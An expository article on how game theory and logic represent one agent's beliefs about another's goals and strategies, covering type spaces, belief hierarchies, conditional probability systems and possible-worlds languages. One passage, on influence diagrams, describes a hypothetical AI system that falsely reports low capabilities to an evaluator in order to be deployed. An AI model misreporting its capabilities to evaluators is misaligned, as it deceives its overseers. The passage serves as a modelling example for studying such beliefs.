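# How to represent one agent's beliefs about another's goals and strategies: probabilistic types, logical descriptions and automata

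## What a belief about another agent's disposition has to contain

Game theory studies decisions in which each agent's outcome depends on what the others choose. An agent in such a situation needs to represent what the others want, what they would do in circumstances that may never arise, and what they believe, including what they believe about the agent itself. Epistemic game theory, which studies players' beliefs about one another, emerged as a research programme in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Logicians and computer scientists have built their own tools, and the three fields represent beliefs about other agents in quite different ways.

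A game, in its simplest form, consists of some players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. It specifies what the players can do and what they want but, as Pacuit and Sack (2009) point out in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, not what they actually do. To get from the game to a player's action, one also needs the player's belief about what the others will do. Suppose that Ann chooses between *u* and *d* while Bob chooses between *l* and *r*. Each gets 3 if they choose *u* and *l*, 1 if they choose *d* and *r*, and nothing otherwise. If Ann gives *l* probability 1/2, she expects 3/2 from *u* and 1/2 from *d*, so *u* is her best reply, meaning the action with the highest expected utility given her belief. *d* is the better choice only if she gives *r* a probability above 3/4.

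### Ann, Bob and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

One example will serve throughout. Ann and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the best reply whatever the other player does, although both would rather have 3 than 1. But Ann and Bob play the game over and over, and each sees the other's move after every round, so what Ann does now may change what Bob does later. She thinks that Bob follows one of three strategies:

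- with probability 1/2, Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the opening round and afterwards copies Ann's previous move;
- with probability 1/4, Grim, which cooperates until Ann defects once and then defects forever;
- with probability 1/4, Always Defect.

These three numbers are Ann's prior, her belief before the first move. Assuming Bob follows one of the three strategies, they fully describe her beliefs about how he will act, but not about his goals or what he expects her to do.

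### Why a predicted action is not enough

Tit for Tat and Grim both open with cooperation and keep cooperating as long as Ann does. They differ only in what Bob would do if Ann defected and then went back to cooperating. Under Tit for Tat, he would cooperate again one round after she did, while under Grim he would defect forever. Neither response occurs if Ann never defects, but she still needs some belief about which one Bob would make to judge whether a single defection is worthwhile.

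So Ann's belief about Bob has to cover much more than the moves she will see. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) treats a strategy for a repeated game as a plan for every period, conditional on every possible history. The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of rounds. In three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Bob might have to move in 21 situations: the opening, the 4 possible outcomes of round one, and the 16 possible outcomes of rounds one and two together. With two actions available in each situation, he has 2²¹ complete plans to choose from, a little over two million. Playing the game once reveals what he does in only three of the 21 situations.

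It is less clear what kind of fact a claim about an unreached situation states. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) raises this difficulty for dynamic games, in which players move at more than one point in time. Assigning Bob a strategy in a game with a single simultaneous move describes what he does, but in a dynamic game it also describes what he would have done. The textbook considers splitting the strategy into a description of Bob's behaviour and Ann's conjecture about what he would do. Some models drop strategies and record only actual choices and the beliefs that players hold when they choose. In either case, counterfactual beliefs seem hard for Ann to avoid, since she can compare cooperating with defecting only if she has a view of what would follow each.

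An agent's disposition has to include what the agent wants as well as what it would do in each situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that other agents' utilities matter to an agent only as information that, combined with beliefs about their rationality, helps to predict their actions. Even for prediction, a plan is not enough, because a plan that settles every move in one game has no obvious application to the next. A Bob who always defects because he expects Ann to defect might cooperate if the payoff for defecting alone fell from 5 to 2, while a Bob who simply wants Ann to do badly would still defect. Both fit the same line of Ann's prior because they follow the same plan in the original game.

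### Four objects of uncertainty

Ann can be unsure of Bob's payoffs, his strategy, his beliefs, or the output of a rule she already knows. The boundaries between these are not sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead lists uncertainty about what the others will do, what they are thinking, how the game is structured and which moves have already been made. Ann and Bob see every past move, so they have no uncertainty of the last kind. The encyclopedia does not list the output of a known rule separately.

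**Payoffs.** Economists began with beliefs about payoffs. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) considers two competing firms that do not know each other's costs or financial resources, so neither can tell what profit the other would make from a given price. Payoffs are the standard example of a state of nature, which is a basic fact that players are uncertain about, as opposed to a fact about what somebody believes. Harsanyi argued that other ignorance about the rules of a game can be modelled as ignorance of payoffs. Suppose we do not know whether an enemy has enough guns for some manoeuvre. We can model a lack of guns as a payoff so low that he would never choose the manoeuvre, because for the analysis this is equivalent to his being unable to make it.

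**Strategy.** An agent can know another's payoffs in full and still not know what the other will do. In the game with *u*, *d*, *l* and *r*, both players may know every number in the table without knowing which of the two good outcomes the other is aiming for. Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that in a game played once, a player needs only an opinion about the opponent's behaviour, because all other opinions can be averaged out. The arithmetic seems right for a single choice, since calculating expected utility requires nothing else. But it is much less helpful for working out where the opinion about behaviour should come from, or how it should change after a surprise. That opinion also doesn't have to be derived from payoffs. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), a paper on computer security, notes that beliefs can be probability distributions over an opponent's possible behaviours or algorithms.

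Bob's action depends on what he expects Ann to do, so Ann needs beliefs about his beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the same game. Bob is either certain that Ann will play *u* or doubtful, giving *u* probability 0.2 and *d* 0.8. Game theorists call each of these conditions a type. Ann gives probability 0.5 to Bob's being certain and playing *l*, 0.4 to his being doubtful and playing *l*, and 0.1 to his being doubtful and playing *r*. Her first-level belief, about his action alone, therefore gives *l* probability 0.9. Her second-level belief is about his action and his belief together. Higher levels are beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and so on. This infinite sequence is Ann's belief hierarchy.

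Ann's belief has to cover Bob's actions and beliefs together, because a belief about whether Bob is rational is a belief about how his choices match his beliefs. A doubtful Bob expects 0.8 from *r* and 0.6 from *l*, so Ann's 0.4 is the probability that Bob plays *l* when, given his own beliefs, he should play *r*. Two separate lists, one of his likely actions and one of his likely beliefs, would not contain that number.

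**The output of a known rule.** Suppose Bob hands Ann the program that will make his moves. In one sense she knows his strategy, but if the program is long she may not know what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs, usually called logical uncertainty. Standard theories of rational choice exclude it because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent believes everything that follows from what it believes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to the binary digit of π in position 10 to the power 100. On the standard account, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose. That is infeasible, and intuition favours the sure 0.6 if the digit is no more predictable than a coin toss.

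Unlimited computing power would not remove every difficulty. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe an offer with two options. One pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, takes the sure option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic, logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to take, but the other would then pay more, so it could not choose the better option without contradicting what it knew. Similar problems can arise when players reason about each other, most plainly when each knows the other's source code. One proposed remedy is to assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what long-running programs will do. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm for this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that one such statement could be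 that the opponent cooperates. Ann does not need these methods against Tit for Tat, which will copy her last move.

### Three families of representation

Harsanyi introduced probabilistic types in a theory published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. If neither player knows the other's payoffs, Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob's payoffs to be, on what she expects him to expect hers to be, and so on without end. Writing out all of these probability distributions would make a model too cumbersome to use. Harsanyi instead gave each player a list of attributes, which covers the unknown parts of the player's payoff function and the player's beliefs about the others. Each possible list is a type. In the example of the two firms, a type combines production costs, financial resources and a state of information. Players know their own types and assign probabilities to those of the others.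 From these probabilities, one can work out the belief hierarchy to any level. A type space, the formal version of this model, needs only a set of types for each player and a rule that assigns each type a probability distribution.

Possible-worlds models come from philosophical logic, and Robert Aumann introduced them to game theory in 1976. A possible world settles the basic facts and also what each agent believes about the worlds. For example, Ann and Bob might both cooperate in two worlds that differ only in whether Bob is sure that Ann will cooperate. Logicians add a language for talking about worlds. Its formulas start from simple statements, such as *p* for "Bob plays Tit for Tat", and build others with "not", "and" and an operator for belief. The formula $B_{\text{Ann}}^{1/2}\,p$ means "Ann gives *p* probability at least 1/2", and it is true under her prior. Here 1/2 is the threshold,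 and the choice of thresholds limits which beliefs the language can express. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2017), in *From Type Spaces to Probability Frames and Back, via Language*, show that a type space converts easily into a set of worlds, but converting back requires a language. This is because a world on its own doesn't have separate labelled parts for the basic facts and the beliefs, so the formulas true at that world are needed to distinguish them.

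Machine models of strategies became a subject of study in the 1980s. A finite automaton has a limited number of internal states, including a starting state, a rule that assigns an output to each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each input. Tit for Tat needs two states. It cooperates in one and defects in the other, and Ann's latest move determines which comes next. Aumann suggested automata for repeated games, and Rubinstein later used them to study players for whom rules of behaviour take effort to follow. Rubinstein conceded that describing a player as a machine is somewhat artificial, but defended it as a reasonable tool in the absence of a more established one. Automata are useful here because a few states cover every history, including those that never occur. When two Grim machines meet, for instance, each has a punishment state that it never enters. Ann's prior is a probability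 distribution over three machines, which she can revise as she watches Bob move. But these machines have no component for what Bob wants or believes, so anything more about him has to be represented separately.

Because of these differences, the three families answer several questions differently. Can a single space contain every belief that one agent might hold about another? Pacuit and Sack note that no finite model contains all coherent hierarchies, and that it is not obvious that an infinite one does. How much of a type affects behaviour, for example when two types differ only at the tenth level of belief about belief? Can Ann find out which disposition Bob has, given that she cannot tell Tit for Tat from Grim unless she defects? What happens to each representation if Bob's rule takes Ann's rule as its input? Which representation comes closest to the beliefs that agents, human or otherwise,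 are observed to hold?

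## Probabilistic type spaces

Harsanyi proposed replacing Ann's infinite belief hierarchy with one probability distribution for each of her types. Her only unknown is then the combination of the state of nature and Bob's type, so she can choose the action with the highest expected utility, as in any other decision under uncertainty.

The proposal seems to give up very little for this convenience. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) explain in *Epistemic Game Theory* that every hierarchy whose levels agree with one another comes from a type in some type space. They treat types merely as labels for the hierarchies, which they regard as the real objects because an analyst could in principle discover them by offering players bets. For their purposes, two types with the same hierarchy are therefore interchangeable. But when types also stand for hard information, such as the result of a study of an object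 up for auction, it can make sense to distinguish two types that have the same beliefs.

### The definition

A type space for Ann and Bob consists of a set $\Theta$ of states of nature, a set of types for each player, $T_A$ and $T_B$, and two maps:

$$\beta_A : T_A \to \Delta(\Theta \times T_B), \qquad \beta_B : T_B \to \Delta(\Theta \times T_A).$$

Here $\Delta(X)$ is the set of probability distributions over $X$, and $\Theta \times T_B$ is the set of pairs of a state of nature and a type of Bob. The map $\beta_A$ assigns each of Ann's types a distribution over these pairs. Infinite sets require technical conditions, such as continuity of the maps, which make no difference in a finite example. Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007) uses a slightly more general version in which Ann and Bob can be uncertain about different facts.

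The definition first introduces types as labels and then uses maps to assign each label beliefs about types, so its circularity is harmless. The circularity is also why one distribution generates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, as *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* points out in developing a kind of type that stops at a finite depth.

The choice of $\Theta$ depends on the question. In an auction, $\Theta$ might contain the possible values of the object on sale, which affect the bidders' payoffs. Game theorists studying how rational players would act usually put strategies in $\Theta$ instead.

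### A space with four types

Suppose that Bob is either a conditional cooperator (state of nature $c$) or a defector (state $d$), and that he knows which. He has type $b_1$ in the first case and $b_2$ in the second. Ann has two possible types, $a_1$ and $a_2$.

| Type | Beliefs about the state of nature and the other player's type |
|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3/4 on $(c, b_1)$, 1/4 on $(d, b_2)$ |
| $a_2$ | 1/4 on $(c, b_1)$, 3/4 on $(d, b_2)$ |
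| $b_1$ | 1/2 on $(c, a_1)$, 1/2 on $(c, a_2)$ |
| $b_2$ | 1 on $(d, a_2)$ |

Ann's first-order belief is her belief about the state of nature alone. Type $a_1$ gives $c$ probability 3/4, the same probability that Ann's original prior gave Tit for Tat and Grim together. Type $a_2$ gives $c$ probability 1/4.

We find her second-order belief by replacing each of Bob's types with that type's first-order belief. Type $b_1$ is certain of $c$, and $b_2$ is certain of $d$. So $a_1$ assigns probability 3/4 to Bob being a conditional cooperator who is certain he is one, and 1/4 to him being a defector who is certain he is one. For $a_2$, these probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. The second-order belief adds little to the first-order belief, because Bob knows his own disposition.

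Bob's opinion of Ann enters at the third level. Type $b_1$ thinks it equally likely that she gives $c$ probability 3/4 and that she gives it 1/4, so on average he expects 1/2. Type $b_2$ is certain that she gives it 1/4. Type $a_1$ therefore expects Bob's estimate of her probability to average 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, well below her actual 3/4. For $a_2$, the average is 5/16, slightly above her actual 1/4. (If one counted levels by beliefs about types instead of beliefs about states of nature, these would already be second-order beliefs.)

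The same substitution works at every level. Write $h^k_B(t_B)$ for the first $k$ levels of belief of Bob's type $t_B$. The next level of belief of Ann's type $t_A$ gives any set $E$ of pairs, each containing a state of nature and $k$ levels of belief for Bob, the probability

$$\beta_A(t_A)\big(\{(\theta, t_B) : (\theta, h^k_B(t_B)) \in E\}\big).$$

In this example, four probabilities determine every level of belief for all four types: those that $a_1$ and $a_2$ give to $b_1$, and those that $b_1$ and $b_2$ give to $a_1$.

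### Payoffs or strategies as states of nature

The higher levels can affect what Ann does, for example in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma where $c$ and $d$ are facts about Bob's payoffs. Ann and a conditional cooperator get only 2 for defecting while the other player cooperates, whereas a defector still gets 5. Defection remains the best reply for $b_2$ whatever Ann does. Ann and $b_1$ each do better by cooperating if they assign probability above 1/2 to the other player cooperating, and are indifferent at exactly 1/2.

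In one possible equilibrium, where every type plays a best reply, $a_1$ and $b_1$ cooperate while $a_2$ and $b_2$ defect. Type $a_1$ expects 9/4 from cooperating and 7/4 from defecting, while $a_2$ expects 3/4 and 5/4 respectively. Type $b_1$ expects 3/2 either way, so he has no reason to change. But if $b_1$ gave $a_1$ a probability even slightly below 1/2, he would defect, and $a_1$ would then defect too, even though her beliefs about Bob's payoffs would be the same.

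All four types defecting is also an equilibrium, since $a_1$ has no reason to cooperate if she expects $b_1$ to defect. The space fixes the players' beliefs about payoffs but not which equilibrium they expect. An analyst who wants to include those expectations can make strategies the states of nature, so that $c$ means "Bob follows Tit for Tat or Grim". Ann's type then contains a belief about what Bob will do. However, the space no longer explains why he would do it, and the analyst has to add an assumption, for example that Bob is rational and that Ann believes he is.

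The definition does not require the players' beliefs to come from a common prior, which is a single distribution over all combinations of types and states that each player updates on learning their own type. Ann and Bob's beliefs cannot come from one. Type $b_2$ is certain that Ann is not $a_1$, so a common prior would have to give the pair $(a_1, b_2)$ probability zero. Since $a_1$ gives $b_2$ a 1/4 chance, the prior would also have to give $a_1$ probability zero. Then $b_1$ must have probability zero, because $b_1$ considers $a_1$ and $a_2$ equally likely, and so must $a_2$, because $a_2$ gives $b_1$ a 1/4 chance. No combination of types would have positive probability, so no such prior exists. This matters because Harsanyi's best-known use of types, which turns ignorance of the game into ignorance of a chance move that picks the types, relies on a common prior.

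### Building types from beliefs

Harsanyi's approach starts from types and derives hierarchies. According to *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017), he left open whether one can construct types from hierarchies and whether one space can contain every possible belief. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that both are possible when the states of nature satisfy certain topological conditions.

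Their construction proceeds one level at a time.

1. Ann's first-level belief $\mu^1$ is a distribution over $\Theta$. Let $T^1_A$ be the set of all such beliefs, and $T^1_B$ the same set for Bob.
2. Her second-level belief $\mu^2$ is a distribution over $\Theta \times T^1_B$, which contains every pair of a state of nature and a first-level belief for Bob. Adding up the probabilities in $\mu^2$ over all of Bob's beliefs leaves a distribution over $\Theta$ alone, and this must equal $\mu^1$. The pairs $(\mu^1, \mu^2)$ that pass this test form $T^2_A$.
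3. At each later step, $\mu^{m+1}$ is a distribution over $\Theta \times T^m_B$. If one ignores the highest level of Bob's beliefs that it covers, what remains must equal $\mu^m$.
4. A type is an infinite sequence $(\mu^1, \mu^2, \mu^3, \ldots)$ that passes the test at every step.

The coherence condition rules out beliefs that give two different probabilities to the same fact. Suppose Ann's first-level belief gives $c$ probability 3/4, but her second-level belief gives a total probability of 0.4 to the pairs in which $c$ is true. In the single-round game with $b_1$ cooperating, her best reply would be to cooperate under the first belief and defect under the second. Siniscalchi makes a similar point, asking which of several first-order beliefs one should use to judge whether a player is rational.

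Mertens and Zamir then showed that Ann's coherent sequences correspond one-to-one with the distributions over $\Theta \times T^*_B$, where $T^*_B$ is the set of Bob's coherent sequences. Harsanyi's shortcut of assigning each type a single distribution of this kind therefore loses none of the information in the infinite sequence, at least for probabilistic beliefs under these conditions.

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel reached the same result in 1993 in a way that makes one assumption easier to see. As Siniscalchi describes it, they begin with all sequences of beliefs, most of them incoherent, and discard the incoherent ones. A coherent Ann might still give positive probability to an incoherent Bob, so they also require Ann to be certain that Bob is coherent, certain that he is certain that she is coherent, and so on. Mertens and Zamir don't need this extra step because, at each level,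 they let Ann's beliefs range only over Bob's coherent sequences. Every type in a type space meets the requirement automatically, so no type space can represent an Ann who suspects Bob of holding contradictory beliefs.

### Beliefs after a surprise

Ann can use an ordinary probability distribution to revise her beliefs only after events to which she gave positive probability. Under Bayes' rule, her new probability for $E$ after learning $C$ is the probability of $E$ and $C$ together divided by the probability of $C$. If $C$ had probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

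Ann can easily end up in this position in the repeated game. Her prior covers Tit for Tat, Grim and Always Defect. Suppose that both players cooperate in the first round, and that in the second Ann cooperates while Bob defects. Always Defect would have defected in the first round, and the other two strategies would have cooperated in the second. Since this rules out all three, Ann can't use her prior to form a belief about what Bob will do in the third round.

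Such beliefs matter even if the surprise never happens. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will always cooperate, and Ann is considering defecting once. If Bob chooses his moves based on his beliefs, Ann has to consider what he would believe after seeing a move he had given probability zero.

A conditional probability system answers this by giving a player a separate distribution for each event that the player might observe. Guarino (2022), in *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events*, traces the idea to work by Alfréd Rényi in 1955 and the name to Roger Myerson in 1986. Write $\nu(E \mid C)$ for the probability of $E$ given $C$. The system has to satisfy three conditions:

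- $\nu(C \mid C) = 1$, so the player believes what she has observed;
- for each $C$, the numbers $\nu(E \mid C)$ form an ordinary probability distribution;
- if $E$ lies inside $D$ and $D$ lies inside $C$, then $\nu(E \mid C) = \nu(E \mid D) \times \nu(D \mid C)$.

The last condition is Bayes' rule in a form that avoids dividing by zero. To apply it, give Ann two more strategies to consider. Slip cooperates in the first round, defects in the second and copies Ann's previous move from then on. Trap cooperates in the first round and defects forever afterwards. Both have probability zero at the start. A possible system for Ann, assuming that she herself cooperates in the first two rounds, is:

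| Bob's strategy | At the start | After he cooperates in round one | After he then defects in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Grim | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always Defect | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Slip | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| Trap | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |

The third condition determines the middle column. Tit for Tat had probability 1/2 and cooperation in the first round had probability 3/4, so the new probability of Tit for Tat must be 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. The condition does not constrain how the last column divides between Slip and Trap, because both sides of the equation are zero for any division. The 3/5 and 2/5 are a further part of Ann's belief, which her original prior did not contain. From then on, she updates them by Bayes' rule. If Bob cooperates in the third round, Trap is impossible and Ann becomes certain of Slip.

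Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi extended this to beliefs about beliefs in 1999. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) describes their first-order conditional beliefs as conditional probability systems over the basic facts, and their second-order ones as systems over those facts together with the other players' first-order conditional beliefs. They showed that types can represent these hierarchies just as they represent ordinary ones, except that each type has a conditional probability system instead of a single distribution. In Guarino's version, players condition only on events about the basic facts. Ann observes Bob's moves and never his beliefs, but her distribution after each observation also covers his types, so his defection in the second round can change her view of what he believes about her.

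Battigalli and Siniscalchi later used this space to study forward induction, in which a player tries to explain another's unexpected move as part of a sensible plan. A conditional probability system can represent Ann's beliefs whether she looks for a purpose behind Bob's defection or dismisses it as a mistake, and the three conditions don't determine which she should do.

### Do players have to know the model?

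The analyst can read all four rows of the table of Ann and Bob's types, but it is less obvious that Ann and Bob can. Aumann held in 1987 that "the model itself must be assumed common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Otherwise, he thought, the model was not fully specified. If he was right, using a type space to describe the players' uncertainty means assuming that they have no uncertainty about the type space itself.

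In *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, Fukuda (2024) expresses this assumption inside the model. He treats a player's beliefs as a signal whose value depends on the state of the world. A player is certain of a signal if, in every state, she believes whatever the signal reveals there. Meta-certainty is his term for certainty of the signals that generate beliefs. A player is meta-certain of her own beliefs exactly when she is introspective, which means, roughly, that she is right about what she does and doesn't believe. Common meta-certainty of the whole model is much more demanding. It holds exactly when, in every state, if a player believes an event, it is common belief that she believes it.

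Ann and Bob fail this test. When Ann is $a_1$, she gives $c$ probability at least 3/4, but $b_1$ thinks there is only an even chance that she does, and $b_2$ is certain she doesn't. They would fail even if both knew the whole table, because the test requires each to know which row describes the other. Aumann's assumption, read as a claim about the table alone, seems weaker than that requirement. A type space in which everyone passed Fukuda's test could not represent uncertainty about other people's beliefs, which is a large part of what type spaces are for.

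Fukuda also asks how much of this certainty game theorists need, taking the iterated elimination of strictly dominated actions as his main case. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. Eliminating such actions can leave others dominated in the smaller game, so the process repeats until no dominated actions remain. By a standard result, players who are rational, and who commonly believe that they are, choose actions that survive. Fukuda shows that this requires each player to be meta-certain only of her own strategy and beliefs, so she need not know how the others' beliefs arise. She must also reason logically, meaning that she believes what follows from her beliefs, never believes both an event and its negation, and believes two events together if she believes each.

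This largely answers the objection, but not for every use of a type space. In the single-round game above, $a_1$ cooperates only because she thinks $b_1$ gives her type a probability of at least 1/2. If she were unsure of that entry in the table, the cooperative equilibrium would be in doubt, though the defector's choice would not. Another response, which Fukuda describes as an informal solution, is to move to a universal space, in which each state specifies what everyone believes. Uncertainty about a row's contents then becomes uncertainty about which row is correct. The drawback is that an enormous space replaces the four-row table.

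### Types that describe nobody

A type space also has to contain every type that any of its types considers possible. Since $b_2$ is certain that Ann is $a_2$, the space must include $a_2$ even if the analyst knows that Ann is $a_1$. Game theorists call a space belief-closed if its types assign no probability to types outside it.

Guarino and Ziegler (2025), in *Capturing Misalignment*, argue that this requirement obscures a common situation, in which one person is wrong about what another believes. In their example, Ann is certain that it will rain in Paris tomorrow, certain that Bob is certain of this too, and so on at every level. Bob is certain that it will not rain and that Ann agrees with him. Each has a coherent hierarchy, but both are wrong about the other's beliefs from the second level upwards.

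The real Ann, $a_r$, expects rain, and the real Bob, $b_n$, expects no rain. Ann thinks she is dealing with $b_r$, a Bob who expects rain, and Bob thinks he is dealing with $a_n$, an Ann who expects no rain. A space containing only $a_r$ and $b_n$ is not belief-closed. Guarino and Ziegler call a space misaligned when, from the analyst's point of view, someone in it gives positive probability to a belief that the other person doesn't hold. They prove that a space is misaligned if and only if it is not belief-closed.

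An analyst can always repair the space by adding $b_r$ and $a_n$, which gives an ordinary type space that represents everybody's beliefs correctly. But this space doesn't distinguish the two real types from the two that exist only in somebody's imagination. In two of the four possible pairings, Ann and Bob agree about the weather and are right about each other, which is not the situation the analyst set out to study.

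Guarino and Ziegler instead give each agent a separate space, which they call an agent-dependent type structure. In the smallest version, Ann's contains $a_r$ and $b_r$, and Bob's contains $b_n$ and $a_n$. Each structure is belief-closed, so the usual methods work inside it. The analyst keeps only the conclusions about the real types. Guarino and Ziegler classify a collection of such structures by whether any of them adds types to the analyst's original list and by whether they all coincide. Standard type spaces are the special case in which the structures add no types and coincide. In the Paris example, the structures add types and differ.

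The classification has consequences for trade. Milgrom and Stokey's 1982 theorem gives conditions, including a common prior, under which rational people will not trade merely because they have received different information. Roughly, each should take the other's willingness to trade as a warning. Guarino and Ziegler adapt the theorem's assumptions to agent-dependent structures and recover a similar result in some cases. But if the structures both add types and differ from one another, speculative trade can occur even when the adapted assumptions hold.

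Guarino and Ziegler acknowledge that, in their setting, an analyst could derive the same predictions from a single standard type space by restricting the conclusions to the real types. They argue that this would not explain where the predictions come from. The difficulty is therefore in how the analyst keeps track of which types are real, not in which beliefs a type space can represent. Their definition of "misalignment" is broader than the word suggests. Any positive probability on a wrong belief is enough, so once the analyst has settled on a single real Bob, the definition covers an Ann who is sensibly unsure about him as well as one who is confidently mistaken.

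### Influence diagrams with inconsistent beliefs

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) applies similar ideas to multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs that represent a game's chance events, decisions and utilities. The model contains a set of diagrams, each paired with a probability distribution for every agent over the whole set. One pairing is explicitly marked as the objective model, which separates the real situation from those that agents merely believe in.

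In their example, a human evaluates an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capabilities, truthfully or not, and the human decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true capabilities, and gets 1 for deploying a truthful system, −5 for deploying an untruthful one and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. It wrongly believes that the human sees only its report and that the human wants to deploy a system with low capabilities. It also believes that this is common knowledge. If its capabilities are high, it will hide them, and the human will see that the report is false and refuse to deploy the system.

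Two models, the human's and the system's, are enough to represent this, even though the hierarchies are infinite. As with the four types of Ann and Bob, no common prior could produce these beliefs. The system is certain of its own model in either case, so a common prior would have to give the human's model probability zero, yet the human is certain of that model. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their diagrams can represent the same situations as games in tree form with incomplete information and no common prior, considered once each agent knows its own beliefs. A Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, always exists if there are finitely many models and actions and the agents remember their past observations and moves.

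But they doubt that it is the right prediction. Since the human is certain that the system's model is false, an equilibrium can assign the human any behaviour within that model, including random choices. The system believes the model, so it would have to expect the human to act irrationally, and nothing in the equilibrium explains why. Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution that limits beliefs to a finite depth and works upwards from the deepest level, assigning each agent a best response at every step.

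## Types as sets of formulas

The table of Ann's and Bob's four types has only two states of nature, one in which Bob is a conditional cooperator ($c$) and one in which he is a defector ($d$). An analyst who also cared whether Bob slept badly last night would need four states, and probably more types to represent beliefs about them. The mathematics works equally well with either set of states, so the reason for drawing one distinction and ignoring another has to come from outside the mathematics.

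Logicians use a language to decide when two types differ. They treat a belief as being about a proposition, which can be put into words. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, observe that contracts, insurance policies and economic experiments all describe uncertain events in words, and they hold that a space of states exists only insofar as an agent can describe the events in it. If Ann bets on Bob's behaviour, a sentence specifies when she wins. Two types of Ann that give every sentence in the language the same probability would agree on the value of every such bet. An analyst who wants to separate them anyway, perhaps because only one has read a report on Bob, can add a sentence about the report to the language. The advantage of this approach is that the analyst must state which differences count.

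### Possible worlds and the threshold language

A possible-worlds model has a set of worlds, a probability distribution over worlds for each agent at each world, and a list of the worlds where each basic proposition is true. Each agent must also be certain of her own beliefs. At any world, she gives probability 1 to worlds where she has the same distribution. Here is such a model for Ann and Bob, in which $c$ now also stands for the proposition that Bob is a conditional cooperator:

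| World | Ann's beliefs | Bob's beliefs | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3/4 on $w_1$, 1/4 on $w_2$ | 1/2 on $w_1$, 1/2 on $w_3$ | true |
| $w_2$ | 3/4 on $w_1$, 1/4 on $w_2$ | 1 on $w_4$ | false |
| $w_3$ | 1/4 on $w_3$, 3/4 on $w_4$ | 1/2 on $w_1$, 1/2 on $w_3$ | true |
| $w_4$ | 1/4 on $w_3$, 3/4 on $w_4$ | 1 on $w_4$ | false |

Ann has the beliefs of type $a_1$ in the first two worlds and of type $a_2$ in the other two. Bob has the beliefs of type $b_1$ where $c$ is true and of type $b_2$ where $c$ is false.

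The threshold language contains basic propositions such as $c$. For any formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$, it also contains $\neg\varphi$ ("not $\varphi$"), $\varphi \wedge \psi$ ("$\varphi$ and $\psi$") and, for each agent $i$ and threshold $r$, the belief formula $B_i^r\,\varphi$.

The formula $B_i^r\,\varphi$ is true at a world if agent $i$'s distribution there gives a total probability of at least $r$ to the worlds where $\varphi$ is true. So $B_{\text{Ann}}^{3/4}\,c$ is true at $w_1$ and $w_2$. At $w_1$ and $w_3$, Bob gives $w_1$ probability 1/2, so $B_{\text{Bob}}^{1/2}\,B_{\text{Ann}}^{3/4}\,c$ is true at both. Putting one agent's operator in front of another's adds a level to the belief hierarchy. The same operator can express "less than $r$" as $\neg B_i^r\,\varphi$ and "at most $r$" as $B_i^{1-r}\,\neg\varphi$.

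### From types to worlds

Bjorndahl and Halpern turn a type space into a possible-worlds model by creating a world for every combination of a state of nature and one type for each player. A player's distribution at a world is that of her type there, extended so that she is certain of her own type. The four-type table yields eight worlds, four of which are in the table above. In the other four, Bob is wrong about his own disposition; for example, he is a defector with the beliefs of $b_1$. The table above omits these worlds because no type gives any of them positive probability. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that the translation preserves the truth of every formula in the language.

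### From worlds back to types

Going the other way is harder because the probabilities don't identify the basic facts. Without the last column of the table, we could not tell that $w_1$ and $w_3$ share anything besides Bob's beliefs. Bjorndahl and Halpern recover the missing structure in four steps.

1. Choose a language, meaning a set of basic propositions and a set of thresholds.
2. For each world, collect every formula that is true there. This set is the world's description. It is satisfiable, which means that all its formulas can be true together at some world of some model, and it is maximal, because for every formula $\varphi$ it contains either $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$.
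3. Split the description. The formulas that contain only basic propositions, "not" and "and" make up the state of nature. Those built from statements about Ann's beliefs make up Ann's type, and those built from statements about Bob's beliefs make up Bob's.
4. Give each type a distribution that agrees with its formulas. If Ann's type contains $B_{\text{Ann}}^r\,\varphi$, her distribution must give $\varphi$ probability at least $r$. If it does not, the probability must be below $r$.

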